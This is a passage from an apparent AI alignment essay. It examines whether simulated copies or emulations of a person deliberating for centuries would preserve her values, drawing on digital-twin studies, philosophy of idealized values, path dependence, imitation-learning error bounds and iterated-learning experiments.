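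The American comparison used 526 voters who met in 2019 for an event called America in One Room. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, gave language models these voters' demographic profiles, asked them the survey questions, had them read balanced briefings and asked again. On questions about political opponents, such as whether those people think clearly, the voters' hostility fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. It rose by 0.50 in GPT-5.1's simulated voters, fell by 1.36 in Gemini 2.0 Flash's and hardly changed in DeepSeek V3's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the real voters also met and talked, while the simulated ones only read. But when Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, so political arguments did not cause that drop.

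Both comparisons are between groups, so they can miss changes in individual members' views. The Korean panel's total moved by a tenth of a point in the final session, but many members could have changed sides in opposite directions. The organizers didn't release individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether any agent changed its mind along with its original. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu et al., 2025) collected private opinions and public messages from 2,788 people in 697 discussion groups and built twins of them. It compared individual messages and whole groups, and found that the twins' groups converged much more strongly than the human ones.

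In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) did compare how each person and their twin changed their minds. They made twins of 341 people who had rated statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, seen other people's ratings and had a chance to revise their own. The twins' revisions correlated only weakly with those of their originals. People mostly kept their first rating, and in 11 of the 12 models the twins moved further toward the group than people did. But the twins were given only demographics and a short personality profile, and seeing other people's ratings involves little deliberation.

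By contrast, *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (Berjawi and Khatoun, 2026) simulated Twitter users' opinions about COVID-19 and the 2020 American election with less than half the individual-level error of the best classical mathematical model. Language models may therefore be useful for predicting how a person's opinions develop on social media. However, the classical models don't use what people write, so beating them doesn't show that a twin responds to a good argument as the original person would.

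No published study seems to have followed particular people through a real deliberation and checked whether the answers of each person's detailed twin changed on the same questions, in the same direction and for similar reasons. Such a study would be the closest available test of whether a re-implemented process matches the reference process, even if it covered only three days. The 526 Americans' answers from before and after their meeting are already public, so part of the data exists. In a better version, researchers would interview people at length and record each twin's predicted changes before the meeting. The twins' predictions would also have to be more accurate than a forecast that nobody changes their mind, which would be right about most people at most meetings.

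## Would accurate humans with unlimited time reach one answer?

A study that followed people and their twins through a deliberation would compare each twin with only one way the original person changed her mind. Over two centuries, the same person might have reached any of several conclusions. If accurate humans don't all reach the same answer, the reference process has a range of possible results, and a copy could match only some of them.

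### Carlsmith's doubts about idealized values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined a view he calls *idealizing subjectivism*, which had been roughly his best guess about ethics. It holds that something is valuable for you because an idealized version of you would value it. On this view, values don't exist independently of Maria, so we can't judge her deliberation by whether it found them. Her conclusions are correct by definition as long as she reached them by the right procedure.

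Idealization would be easy to check in an imaginary AI with a line of code for maximizing paperclips. Designers could give the AI more knowledge and then confirm that the line was still there. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such line. They have a messy mix of desires, habits and beliefs, which idealization is supposed to turn into something definite. Nobody can check whether idealization preserved Maria's values, because its result defines what her values are.

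Defining the right procedure for Maria as the one she would choose if she were idealized is circular, like asking a town to pick its voting system by a vote under the best system. Bad procedures also pass this test easily. Someone who brainwashed Maria into living for paperclips could make her grateful for it, and she would then sincerely recommend brainwashing. Designers could instead use the procedure she prefers today, but then she could never discover that she had chosen badly, and she might prefer one that spares her from learning anything upsetting about her father. Extra checking doesn't settle which procedure is right either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with ten more checking every step, and then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

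Christiano's reply, probably the best available, is to improve people in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. People now think about ethics while they compete with each other and try to avert catastrophes, and most would trust a version of themselves without those pressures to choose further improvements. Carlsmith found this reasonable. But Christiano thought the method would quickly lose its value after the obvious improvements were made, and that even those can favor one part of a person over another. For example, a quiet year away from her family might look like an obvious improvement in Maria's conditions, but it would also weaken her loyalty to her father before she had considered whether to keep it.

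Carlsmith next raises the problem of *indeterminacy*, meaning that an acceptable procedure may have no single result. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about this has to decide whether "full information" includes reading the book. The change looks like brainwashing to her now, but will look like insight if she goes through it. More facts won't help her decide, because even a complete set wouldn't settle how to weigh her conflicting wishes.

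One response is to tolerate some imprecision, as people do when they use the word "bald" without knowing exactly how few hairs it takes. Carlsmith's possible idealized selves may disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them would want to spend all their resources eating bricks, so that would be a mistake for him. This approach works well for ruling out awful futures, and might be enough to meet the "not terrible" bar that Christiano set in 2012. It gives an AI little guidance on questions where the idealized selves disagree, which could easily include questions about cattle.

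The third problem is *passivity*. Suppose somebody has full information and asks what she should do. According to the theory, she should do whatever she would do with full information. She already has it, so this answer doesn't help her decide. Carlsmith thinks the theory treats values as something to look up, when at some point a person has to choose. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self, since a prediction about what he would become is just another fact for him to respond to.

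A defender can avoid the loop, as Carlsmith allows, by defining value through desires, which arise without anyone first asking what they ought to desire. He also thinks people can treat hypothetical selves as advisors and decide how far to trust each one, so Maria could choose to defer to the Maria of two centuries from now. But people can normally stop listening to an advisor, and Maria loses that option if an AI has permanently adopted the advisor's value formulation.

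### The same arguments in a different order

Deliberation is *path dependent* if its end point depends on the order of events and arguments as well as on a person's starting values. A commenter named Marcello raised this objection to Yudkowsky's early writing on ethics, noting that which arguments you came to trust could depend even on "the mood you were in upon hearing them". In Carlsmith's example, a man meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is keen on cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency in Delaware. He moves there with her and is soon reading Seneca and spending his time with libertarians.

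The order in which people encounter facts and arguments might change the values they reach. Suppose two exact copies of Maria both visit a slaughterhouse and read an essay arguing that a painless death takes nothing from an animal without plans. One visits first and watches a steer back away from the gate. When she later reads the essay, she decides that its author has never seen an animal try to stay alive. The other reads the essay first, and when she sees the same steer back away, she concludes that the gate frightens cattle and needs a better design. Ten years later, although both know all the same facts and arguments, one is campaigning to close slaughterhouses and the other to improve them.

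A numerical example shows how this could last. Maria's view is scored from −10 (painless slaughter is fine) to +10 (it is wrong), and both copies start at 0. The visit adds 4 and the essay subtracts 4. Each counts in full if Maria is undecided or already leans that way, and half if it goes against her current view. The copies consider the visit and the essay in different orders in the first round, but in every later round both consider the visit first.

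| After round | Copy that made the visit first | Copy that read the essay first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −2 |
| 2 | +4 | −4 |
| 3 | +6 | −6 |
| 4 | +8 | −8 |
| 5 and later | +8 | −10 |

With more time, the copies move further apart until they reach opposite ends of the scale. Each end has its own *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which the process leads to that end. One week's difference in reading put the copies in different basins.

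If Maria gave each argument its full weight, both copies would finish every round at 0 and the order would not matter. The order matters only because she discounts whatever goes against her current view. In two centuries, an accurate Maria might well notice this habit and try to correct it. Scientists who correct a bias can check whether their predictions improve, but it is much less clear how Maria could check how much weight the frightened steer deserves.

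Researchers disagree about whether correct reflection would lead to a single answer. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* describes people in AI alignment who regularly say that it shouldn't matter who does the job, as long as it is done correctly, because there should be a "path-independent attractor-well", a single endpoint that can be reached by different routes. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* argues instead that human values have no single endpoint on reflection. It also suggests that an AI's creators could influence the outcome through the standards they set for what counts as a human value.

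That dispute is about humanity as a whole. In the discussion of *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth wasn't sure that even one person's values always settle into a unique equilibrium, and guessed that it depends on the environment. Carlsmith called it an empirical question and guessed that individual deliberators would be fairly sensitive to their starting conditions. One defender of indirect normativity proposed letting deliberation run until it had probably converged. That would help if everyone were slowly approaching the same answer, but the two Marias in the table have both converged by round five, on different answers.

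### When exact copies disagree with each other

Suppose that 60 percent of accurate Marias would end up opposing all slaughter for food and 40 percent would end up accepting it if it is painless. Two accurate Marias picked at random then disagree with probability

2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

Now take a flawed copy whose runs split evenly between the two views. It disagrees with a randomly picked accurate Maria with probability

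0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50.

On this question, the flawed copy's answer would differ from the original's only two percentage points more often than two runs of the original would differ from each other.

The rate of disagreement can also make a copy look better than it is. A copy that always opposes slaughter lacks whatever in Maria could have led her to the other view, yet it disagrees with accurate Marias only 40 percent of the time, less often than they disagree with each other. Comparing how often each answer occurs avoids this problem. The evenly split copy differs from the accurate Marias by 0.1 on the scale the distinguisher used, and the copy that always opposes slaughter differs by 0.4.

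The spread of answers will also vary from question to question. Perhaps 999 in 1,000 accurate Marias would condemn torture for entertainment. If the copy approves of it in one run out of ten, it disagrees with accurate Marias about fifty times as often as they disagree with each other, which is too often to attribute to chance.

A wide spread of answers would be a problem for the whole approach, even with a perfect copy. Under the scores in the earlier example, if Maria ended up opposing slaughter but the AI adopted painless slaughter, she would lose 70 percent of the possible gain. Designers who ran a perfect copy once would have a 40 percent chance of getting that answer.

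### What centuries could do to an accurate person

The two Marias stayed sane and kept working, but when Christiano published his formalization in 2012, commenters doubted that anyone would. One asked him to imagine being kidnapped, put in a box and told to spend the rest of his life on an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. The commenter thought a person might be mentally ill after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite, and that an accurate simulation would do the same. The easy remedies have drawbacks. Removing the capacity for resentment changes the person. Entertainment may distract her or alter her values, and if the simulation stops once she has an answer, she may think mostly about her approaching death.

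Christiano pointed out that the person in his proposal can use her unlimited computer to create a pleasant home and company for herself. Another commenter objected that she would have to organize a whole society alone while keeping her own values and everyone else's from drifting, which the commenter considered far too hard for one person. Years later, Wei Dai similarly argued that a person alone for even a few years would probably go crazy, so how to set up a group was a more urgent problem than value drift. Someone suggested simulating an ordinary town, with stocked shops and running water, for a research team of at least thirty and preferably a few hundred, including friends and family. They would stay for a few years, because the proposer considered anything much longer than a human lifespan dangerous. This would address loneliness but wouldn't give the team centuries to think.

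The unlimited computer also creates temptations. The commenter with the box pictured someone who makes himself an attractive companion, deteriorates from there, and puts off the moral question indefinitely. He suggested testing such a process under good conditions to see whether it passes basic checks. A test could easily catch someone who never goes back to work, but it would be harder to judge someone who comes back convinced that pleasure is all that matters. Carlsmith gives a similar example, in which people who regularly use a bliss machine come to see time in it as the highest good. He doesn't know whether to call this addiction or discovery.

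Christiano himself pointed out that a person with an infinitely powerful computer would quickly realize that she was hypothetical. He expected that this realization would change his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people. Such a change in her views might be an improvement, since she would know something about hypothetical people that nobody else does, but it would also serve her interests.

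Wei Dai raised the broader worry that the community might decide in favor of selfishness and have the AI neglect the living humans. He thought CEV had the same problem, because "me" in a selfish wish refers to whoever makes the wish. Even strict fairness could have a similar result. If the community grew to a trillion people and the AI treated everyone equally, the eight billion living humans would receive less than 1 percent of its attention.

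There are some grounds for hope. Wyeth expects that a typical emulation would protect its original if it gained power. Carlsmith expects that a version of himself who could observe the whole world from outside would gradually lose interest in the fortunes of Joe Carlsmith in particular, but Wei Dai saw no reason why his own idealized self would do the same. Even if the simulated people were protective or impartial in these ways, they might not adopt the values that the original would have reached herself.

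People who deliberate for a long time will also encounter many arguments, and some may persuade them without being right. Carlsmith, who credits Carl Shulman with help here, considers one warning sign: the method of persuasion would have worked whatever the message was. This test flags a hypnotic pattern of pixels. But it also flags love of one's hometown, since a person who had grown up elsewhere would love a different town, and it misses a bad argument that persuades because of what it claims. Carlsmith also considers an idea so compelling that it wins over every version of him on the way to full information. Under a theory that defines value as whatever fully informed people endorse, this might not count as an error.

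A commenter on Carlsmith's essay connected this with what the novelist R. Scott Bakker calls "crash space", conditions in which human rules of thumb stop working because the things they rely on have changed. The commenter would trust a wiser version of himself more than he trusts his current self, as long as that version stayed within the range of minds that evolution produced. This limit lowers the risk, but it also rules out most of what an unlimited computer could add to a person's abilities.

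A community's values can change without anyone being persuaded. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, argues that modern cultures drift more than those of a few centuries ago because their norms change faster, fewer cultures die out when their norms serve them badly, and there are fewer distinct cultures. He expects digital minds to face much harsher selection, since people could copy them faster than the economy grows, which would push their wages down to subsistence level. His reasoning suggests that Christiano's community would be prone to drift. Nobody there needs wages, so selection would be weak, and if the members are all copies of one person, they would start with very little variety.

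Hanson is mainly concerned with whether cultures survive, and a culture could be bad at surviving and still be right about cattle. He also thinks people should accept changes in digital minds' values if humans would have gone through changes of roughly the same kind and size anyway. In an older LessWrong discussion, someone argued that a mixture of progress and drift is still an improvement unless the starting point is special. Maria's starting point is special because the exercise is meant to find out what she in particular would come to value.

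### Dai and Wyeth: does anyone need the correct answer?

Wei Dai pressed Wyeth on this in 2025. Dai argued that if there are facts about how a person ought to turn fuzzy, conflicting wishes into definite preferences, an emulation of that person might lack the ability or interest to do the philosophy needed to discover them. A more accurate copy would not help, because it would reproduce the person's weakness at philosophy.

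Wyeth leaned toward thinking there are no such facts. He thought a person's values are about as complicated as her mind, so you more or less have to run the mind to find out what they are. He also said his plan didn't depend on this. He argued that some emulations might work out their values even if others couldn't, and that they would have plenty of time once the immediate danger from AI had passed. If nobody could do it, he thought, no other plan would solve the problem either. He proposed choosing the first emulations carefully for philosophical competence.

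Dai replied that many people would oppose this selection because the chosen few would not represent humanity. Philosophical competence goes along with atheism, for example. He also feared that people with the resources of entire stars or galaxies might do something terrible, or just waste most of what was possible. Elsewhere, he worried that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they play, and that some of these games make people want to freeze their views against further reflection.

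Wyeth took the danger of terrible outcomes seriously and hoped that good government among emulations could prevent them. He admitted that the human record is poor, since countries with laws against animal cruelty also have factory farms. He was less troubled by waste and could accept losing 10 or 20 percent of humanity's potential, partly because most of the things he wants matter less to him the more of them there are, and partly because he doesn't believe in "correct" values. "I'm trying not to die here," he wrote. Dai answered that even the wish not to die is unclear. For instance, if most copies of a person live in simulations, that person's survival may depend mainly on what the simulators want. Wyeth replied that he still avoids driving recklessly despite such possibilities.

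They also disagreed about what to do first. Dai would stop AI development for at least several decades, and probably enhance human intelligence, until people understand how philosophy makes progress. They could then build an AI good at philosophy to help with the rest. Wyeth would welcome a pause but doubts that a very long one is possible, because a pause gets harder to enforce as computing power gets cheaper.

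Wyeth's argument is convincing if the alternative is extinction, because a future run by somewhat mistaken people is much better than one with no people. But he would accept losing 10 or 20 percent, and measuring that loss requires a scale. By the scores that Maria would give after two centuries, letting cattle breeds die out is within his limit, while painless slaughter is far outside it. Nobody knows those scores before the deliberation. If there are no correct values and accurate Marias end up with different scores, the same policy could be a small loss to one of them and a disaster to another.

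### Armstrong's objection

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong distinguishes thinking that solves a problem from thinking that changes the thinker's values. He would be fairly comfortable having ten copies of himself spend a subjective week on each of ten theorems and return proofs or counterexamples. But he thinks an instruction to do whatever he would do after ten thousand years of thinking about morality invites value drift. He also suspects that the word "simulation" makes people less critical. Colleagues would immediately point out the flaws in a plan to lock AI safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years and see what they came up with.

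Armstrong argues that such a process cannot serve as the *definition* of human values. People can already describe ways it might fail, such as harmful social pressure or an ideal environment that twists the people inside. But if human values are by definition whatever the process produces, then even the twisted people's conclusions are correct. Anyone who calls that result a failure must be using another standard. He would like to work out that standard first, so that designers could automate the check and include it in the definition.

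One reply was that the people inside can describe these failures too, and could prevent any failure somebody could predict by quarantining parts of their own process and examining them from outside. Armstrong called this an almost fully general way of leaving problems to our wiser selves. He had found some of the problems himself, and he doubted that other people in that situation would have found them, or found them before altering themselves. Designers could include many different people to cover each other's blind spots, but a larger group makes social trouble more likely.

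Another participant thought the people inside only needed to start with the most important considerations, since they could find the rest from there. That is plausible for the dangers people have already thought of, but it assumes that the starting list is long enough to keep the group from going wrong until it discovers the others.

Someone also asked why present people should be better placed to solve these problems than their simulated successors. Armstrong answered that we understand the pressures on us now better than the pressures in a simulation, and that we agree more with our present values than with those of possible future selves. He would therefore settle questions about values early and leave technical problems to the simulated people. Wei Dai was less sure that the present is safer. He expected the real world to become strange enough to cause drift fairly soon, so a well-built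 virtual environment might be safer. If he is right, the living Maria's values would also be at risk of drifting during her two centuries.

Armstrong gives another reason to want a theory of values before relying on a long deliberation. In ordinary life, what people choose, what they say they want, what they later regret and what they would endorse on reflection agree fairly well, so any of these can serve as a guide to their values. In extreme situations they may all disagree, and choosing between them requires a theory that nobody has. After two centuries of deliberation, for example, Maria might still order beef, say that she opposes slaughter, and regret having spent so much of her life on the question.

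## How does a small difference in values grow over repeated steps?

Over two centuries of deliberation, a copy of Maria will take many steps, each slightly differently than she would. How far apart the two end up depends on the size of the new error at each step and on how later steps change earlier errors.

### Multiply, then add

Let d measure how far the copy's values are from Maria's, from 0 for full agreement to 1 for opposite ends of the scale. A step could be one level of HCH, one of Leake's weeks, or one cycle of amplification and distillation. In the simplest model, each step multiplies the existing difference by a factor L and adds a new error e:

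dₙ = L·dₙ₋₁ + e

Two steps give d₂ = L(L·d₀ + e) + e = L²·d₀ + L·e + e. After n steps the difference is

dₙ = Lⁿ·d₀ + e(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹),

and unless L is exactly 1, the sum in brackets equals (1 − Lⁿ)/(1 − L). With an error of 0.01 per step and no difference at the start, the results are:

| L | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.088 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.57 | Off the scale since step 26 |

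At L = 0.9, old errors fade, and the difference never exceeds e/(1 − L), which is 0.1. At L = 1.1, the oldest errors matter most because they have had the longest time to grow. An initial difference fades or grows in the same way, so one of 0.05 contributes 0.006 after 20 steps at L = 0.9 and 0.34 at L = 1.1.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this formula as an upper limit for programs that predict far ahead by feeding each prediction into the next. To follow their proof, suppose a second copy replaces the real Maria just before the last step. This substitute and the copy that has been running all along start the step in different places, so they end it at most L times as far apart as they started. The substitute differs from the real Maria only by one step's error. Adding these two distances gives the recursion.

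The proof also works with Maria and the copy swapped, so the limit holds with the smaller of their two L's. If Maria's thinking tends to shrink differences, this limits how far apart their values grow, even when the copy's thinking does not shrink them. But e must be at least as large as the copy's error in every situation, including strange ones that no tester has tried.

### What would make L larger or smaller than 1?

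Nobody has measured L for deliberation about values. Measuring it directly would require the same person to deliberate at least twice from slightly different starting values, which only an excellent emulation could do.

Some features of a deliberation would probably push L below 1. Two versions of Maria have a reason to move closer together if they read the same research on cattle, have to answer the farmer's objections, or regularly go back to recordings of the original Maria. A copy that wanted Maria to correct it could lower L deliberately, if it could recognize what needed correcting.

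Other features would push L above 1. A copy that cares slightly less about animals may read slightly less about them, and then care less still. If it chooses its own companions, it may choose people who agree with it. The most dangerous step is probably one where the copy edits its own mind or picks its successor, because its current values then determine all later ones.

L can also vary with a person's current view. In the earlier example, a slaughterhouse visit added 4 points to Maria's score and an essay took away 4, but each had only half its effect when it went against her current view. Marias who begin at +1 and +5 both end up at +8, so the difference between them disappears. A Maria who begins at 0 gains 4 from the visit and loses 2 from the essay, so she finishes the first round at +2. One who begins at −0.1 gains only 2 from the visit and loses 2 from the essay, so she finishes where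 she began. The difference between these two grows from 0.1 to 2.1 in that round, which makes L equal to 21, and it eventually reaches 8.1.

Differences can still shrink toward zero over a long process that includes a few steps like that. *Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus* (2026), which studies repeated transformations of meaning, proves that they do if the logarithm of L is below zero on average. Suppose L alternates between 1.5 and 0.6. The ordinary average is 1.05, which looks like growth, but each pair of steps multiplies the difference by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The theorem assumes that both versions go through the same sequence of transformations. It doesn't apply to the Marias at 0 and −0.1, because no later round brings them back together.

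The effect of repeated steps also depends on the task. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, found that a language model's texts stabilized under repeated paraphrasing but not under repeated negation, though he measured the similarity of texts, not of values.

### Random errors and errors in one direction

The table assumes that every error points the same way. Suppose instead that L is 1 and each error of 0.01 is independent and equally likely to move the copy toward accepting painless slaughter or away from it. The errors then partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 100 steps, the typical total is 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. If the errors all point the same way, the total is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0, the whole length of the scale.

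Real errors would be partly random and partly systematic, and the systematic part could be too small to notice. If each step adds a random error of 0.01 and a constant lean of 0.001, someone who inspects a few steps will see almost nothing except noise. After 100 steps, though, the lean adds up to 0.1, as much as the noise typically does, and from then on the lean dominates. Over Leake's 5,200 weeks, the noise would typically add up to 0.72, and the lean would have carried the copy to the end of the scale long before then. Over that many steps, even purely random errors are a serious problem unless L is below 1. At L = 0.9, they would level off at about 0.02.

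Random errors can also destroy a mixed attitude, even if they favor neither side of it. People often reproduce the frequencies they have seen, with small errors. Ferdinand explains in *Probability matching as a cognitive basis of cultural drift* that if these errors have the simplest statistical form, the process is equivalent to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is. Suppose Maria orders beef on six evenings in ten, and each copy in a chain watches ten evenings of the copy before it and adopts the frequency it sees. The average over many chains stays at 60 percent, but the figure in each chain changes at random until it reaches 0 or 100 percent, where it stays. About six chains in ten end with a copy that always orders beef and the rest with one that never does, so none keeps Maria's mixed attitude. Ferdinand adds that people and learning algorithms can make other kinds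 of errors, which would produce different drift.

### A million copies with the same flaw

An HCH tree can put the same question to thousands of copies and average their answers, which reduces independent errors but not a bias that all the copies share. If the copies' answers scatter independently around Maria's own, with a typical error of 0.1, the average of 10,000 answers is off by only about 0.001. If every copy also leans 0.05 in the same direction, the average is off by about 0.05, and using a million copies would not reduce that error.

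Most cases lie in between. Let s be the typical error of one copy and r the correlation between the errors of any two. The typical error of an average over N copies is

s·√(r + (1 − r)/N).

With r = 0.25, even an unlimited number of copies only halves the error. Copies of one model have the same weights, learned from the same records, so r should be close to 1 for flaws that come from the model itself. Rewording the question or letting the answers vary by chance reduces only the part of the error that differs between copies. Training ten separate models on Maria's letters would reduce errors caused by accidents of training, but all ten would still lack information about her father's shop, because the letters leave it out.

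The tree can also make a shared flaw worse, because the flaw acts at every level. Suppose each copy, when it combines the notes it receives, gives Maria's loyalty to her father 5 percent less weight than she would. After seven levels, about 70 percent of the weight is left (0.95⁷). Having ten copies at each level doesn't help, because all ten make the same error. A copy assigned to look for neglected considerations might catch it, but that copy has the same sense of what counts as neglect. Copies of other people have different blind spots and could probably catch more, but the more their judgment shapes the answer, the less it is Maria's.

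### When a copied expert leaves the familiar road

Imitation learning has a mathematical theory of how such errors accumulate. In *behavior cloning*, its simplest method, a program learns from records to predict what an expert does in each situation, and then acts on its predictions. Suppose the clone makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the expert gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an earlier result that over T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, the clone's extra cost can reach

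T²ε.

The formula has two factors of T because the clone has T chances to slip, and each slip can hurt its performance for the rest of the run. A cloned driver who drifts toward the edge of the road sees a view that the careful expert never recorded, doesn't know what to do, and drifts further. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, isolated slips would add up to a loss of 0.1, while the formula allows 10. In some problems, the loss does come close to the formula's limit.

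Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, sends the expert into those unfamiliar situations. The clone acts, the expert looks at the situations it reached and states what she would have done in each, and the clone trains again on everything collected so far. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about

uTε,

where ε is now the error on the situations that the learners themselves reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If she can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost is linear in T. If a slip is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the square comes back.

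Both kinds of slip could occur in Maria's case. A poor summary in one week's notes does little harm if the next Maria can spot it and redo the work. But if the copy erases the records of the slaughterhouse, or fills its community with people who share its new view, a later Maria would inherit the results.

The method also assumes an expert who can answer correctly in any situation the learner reaches. Driving instructors can do that for roads, but the living Maria can only give her present reaction to a page from year 150, as with Cohen's rule for asking her. Ross and colleagues' guarantee holds if the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to T, even when u is small. With 5,200 one-week steps and as many rounds, she would also have to answer 27 million questions, each about a week of work. That many would be enough for the guarantee and may be far more than necessary, but the theorem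 doesn't support a plan to ask her only occasionally.

Under better conditions, the clone's shortfall relative to the expert need not grow with the square of T. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the growth depends on how the clone learns. They trained clones to maximize the log probability of the expert's recorded actions. With this training, the shortfall grows only linearly with T if the models that training can choose from include the expert, one policy covers all steps, and the expert acts predictably. If the total stakes also stay fixed however long the run is, as in a deliberation where only the final formulation of values counts, the shortfall does not grow at all. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer runs did not make their clones worse.

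This is the theory's most encouraging result for anyone who wants to run a long deliberation. But the guarantee requires recordings of complete expert runs as long as the one the clone must perform, and nobody has recorded a person deliberating for two centuries. It also requires that the expert be among the available models, and Byrnes doubts that this holds when a transformer has to imitate a person's learning.

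Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied the case where no available model matches the expert exactly. Even if one model is very close, standard training can select another whose error grows with the number of steps. The same problem affects every method that adds up separate losses for separate steps, including methods that query the expert as DAgger does. Unlimited computation makes it possible to avoid this growth, but they showed that for one simple family of models, no efficient algorithm can remove it entirely, given a standard assumption from cryptography. So if no available model can represent how Maria changes, asking her more questions may not stop the error from growing.

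Errors can also grow much faster than quadratically. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Simchowitz and colleagues, in which a common way of cloning continuous movements compounds errors exponentially, even for some simple sets of policies. It then proves that the exponential growth disappears if disturbances die out by themselves and the clone always reacts similarly to nearly identical situations. The total loss is then at most about T times the sum of the one-step errors. The exponential growth corresponds to L above 1, and the case where disturbances die out corresponds to L below 1.

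### A human who makes mistakes

All of this treats the expert as right by definition, but Maria gets tired and sometimes says things she doesn't mean. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an expert who usually acts as she should but has some probability of lapsing at each step. The clone has to match how she would act without the lapses. If it has only recordings, the number it needs grows exponentially with the length of the task. If she lapses in 1 percent of steps, only about one 1,000-step run in 23,000 contains no lapse.

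If the clone can ask the expert about the situations it reaches, the number of rounds grows only with the square of the length, even though her answers contain just as many lapses. Sriraman and colleagues tested this on sums of 31 numbers, with a teacher who was wrong a fifth of the time, and on school mathematics problems, with an unreliable language model as the teacher. Asking the teacher clearly worked better than learning from recordings alone in both tests. This supports continuing to consult a fallible human, at least on questions she can answer correctly when she doesn't slip.

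The theorem assumes that the expert's lapses follow a known pattern or, if she is predictable, that they are rare enough for her true answer to still stand out. If Maria dismisses an argument one time in ten because she is hungry, the method can learn to ignore those dismissals. But if she dismisses it nine times in ten out of loyalty to her father, her answers don't show that the loyalty is a mistake. It may not be a mistake, but in the reference process she eventually decided that much of her resistance had come from it.

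### Chains that converge on the learner

Psychologists have studied a different kind of chain, called *iterated learning*, in which each person learns from what the previous person produced. The learners in their main model are Bayesian. Each starts with a *prior*, a set of expectations from before seeing any data. She combines it with the data to reach a conclusion, then uses that conclusion to generate data for the next learner. If all learners have the same prior and receive nothing from outside the chain, the chain ends up reproducing the prior, whatever message it began with.

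Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, calculated how fast this happens when the message is a single quantity. Let x₀ be its original value and μ the value that the learners expect beforehand. After n learners, the expected value is

μ + cⁿ(x₀ − μ), with c = 1/(1 + σ²/(m·τ²)).

Here m is the number of examples each learner sees, σ² is how much the examples vary, and τ² is how widely the learners' expectations are spread. If σ² and τ² are equal, nine examples give c = 0.9. Each learner then keeps 90 percent of the signal, so after 20 learners 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent, remains. With 99 examples, c is 0.99 and 82 percent remains after 20 learners. More examples slow the loss but don't change the end point.

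Suppose Maria's unease about beef is 8 out of 10, the learners' prior is 3, and c is 0.9. After 20 steps the expected value is 3 + 0.12 × 5, or about 3.6. Anyone who watched only the later steps would see the values settling down. Two chains that started from very different people would also end up agreeing. Convergence is therefore no evidence that a chain has preserved the original person's values, since it can converge by losing everything specific to that person.

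The first row of the earlier table describes the same process. If Maria is 0.1 away from the prior and each step moves the copy a tenth of the remaining distance, then L is 0.9, e is 0.01, and after 20 steps the copy has moved 0.088, or 88 percent of the way to the prior. A low L keeps the copy close to the original only if the process pulls it toward something that is also close to the original.

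The prior depends on the design. In repeated distillation, it is whatever the network defaults to when its training examples leave something open. In Leake's chain, if every link is an accurate Maria, it is Maria's outlook on that Monday morning. That is a much better prior, but it works against growth. If the Maria of link 40 learned something at the slaughterhouse and failed to put it into words, the Maria of link 41 fills the gap from her old outlook.

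Experiments with people fit the model fairly well. Griffiths and colleagues taught participants to match bars of different lengths to heights on a vertical slider. Each participant's answers were then used to train the next, forming a chain. The first participant in each chain learned to match longer bars to lower positions, the reverse of what people tend to expect. When participants trained on four examples, all five chains flipped to the expected relationship after one to ten generations. With 40 examples, only two of five chains flipped, and the other three kept the original relationship for all 11 generations. Showing four examples ten times each preserved the original relationship as well as showing 40 different ones.

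Convergence to the prior is exact only if the learners are perfectly Bayesian, know how their data arise, and choose each conclusion with the probability they give it (Ferdinand and Zuidema, *An experiment in iterated function learning*). Otherwise the prior still influences the result, but so do the data and the way learners choose. In the paper's small experiment, participants matched the length of one bar to another, and the chains started from random pairs of lengths. Five of the eight chains reached the expected relationship, and three had not clearly settled. A chain of model copies won't meet the strict conditions, so the theory gives a reason to expect a pull toward the model's own tendencies but doesn't let us predict exactly where the chain will stop.

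### Does the world correct facts and leave values alone?

A chain can avoid falling back to the prior if its learners also receive outside evidence. In *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony*, Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014) had participants work out which of eight blocks were "blickets". Each participant saw a few of the blocks tested on an unreliable detector, along with the previous participant's complete classification. Errors fell over the first few generations. In most conditions the improvement then leveled off, in some cases well short of the right answer. In the paper's model, learners who pass on the probability they assign to every possibility eventually find the right answer, however little each of them sees. Beppu and Griffiths had earlier found no long-term benefit when learners passed on only examples that looked the same as evidence from the world.

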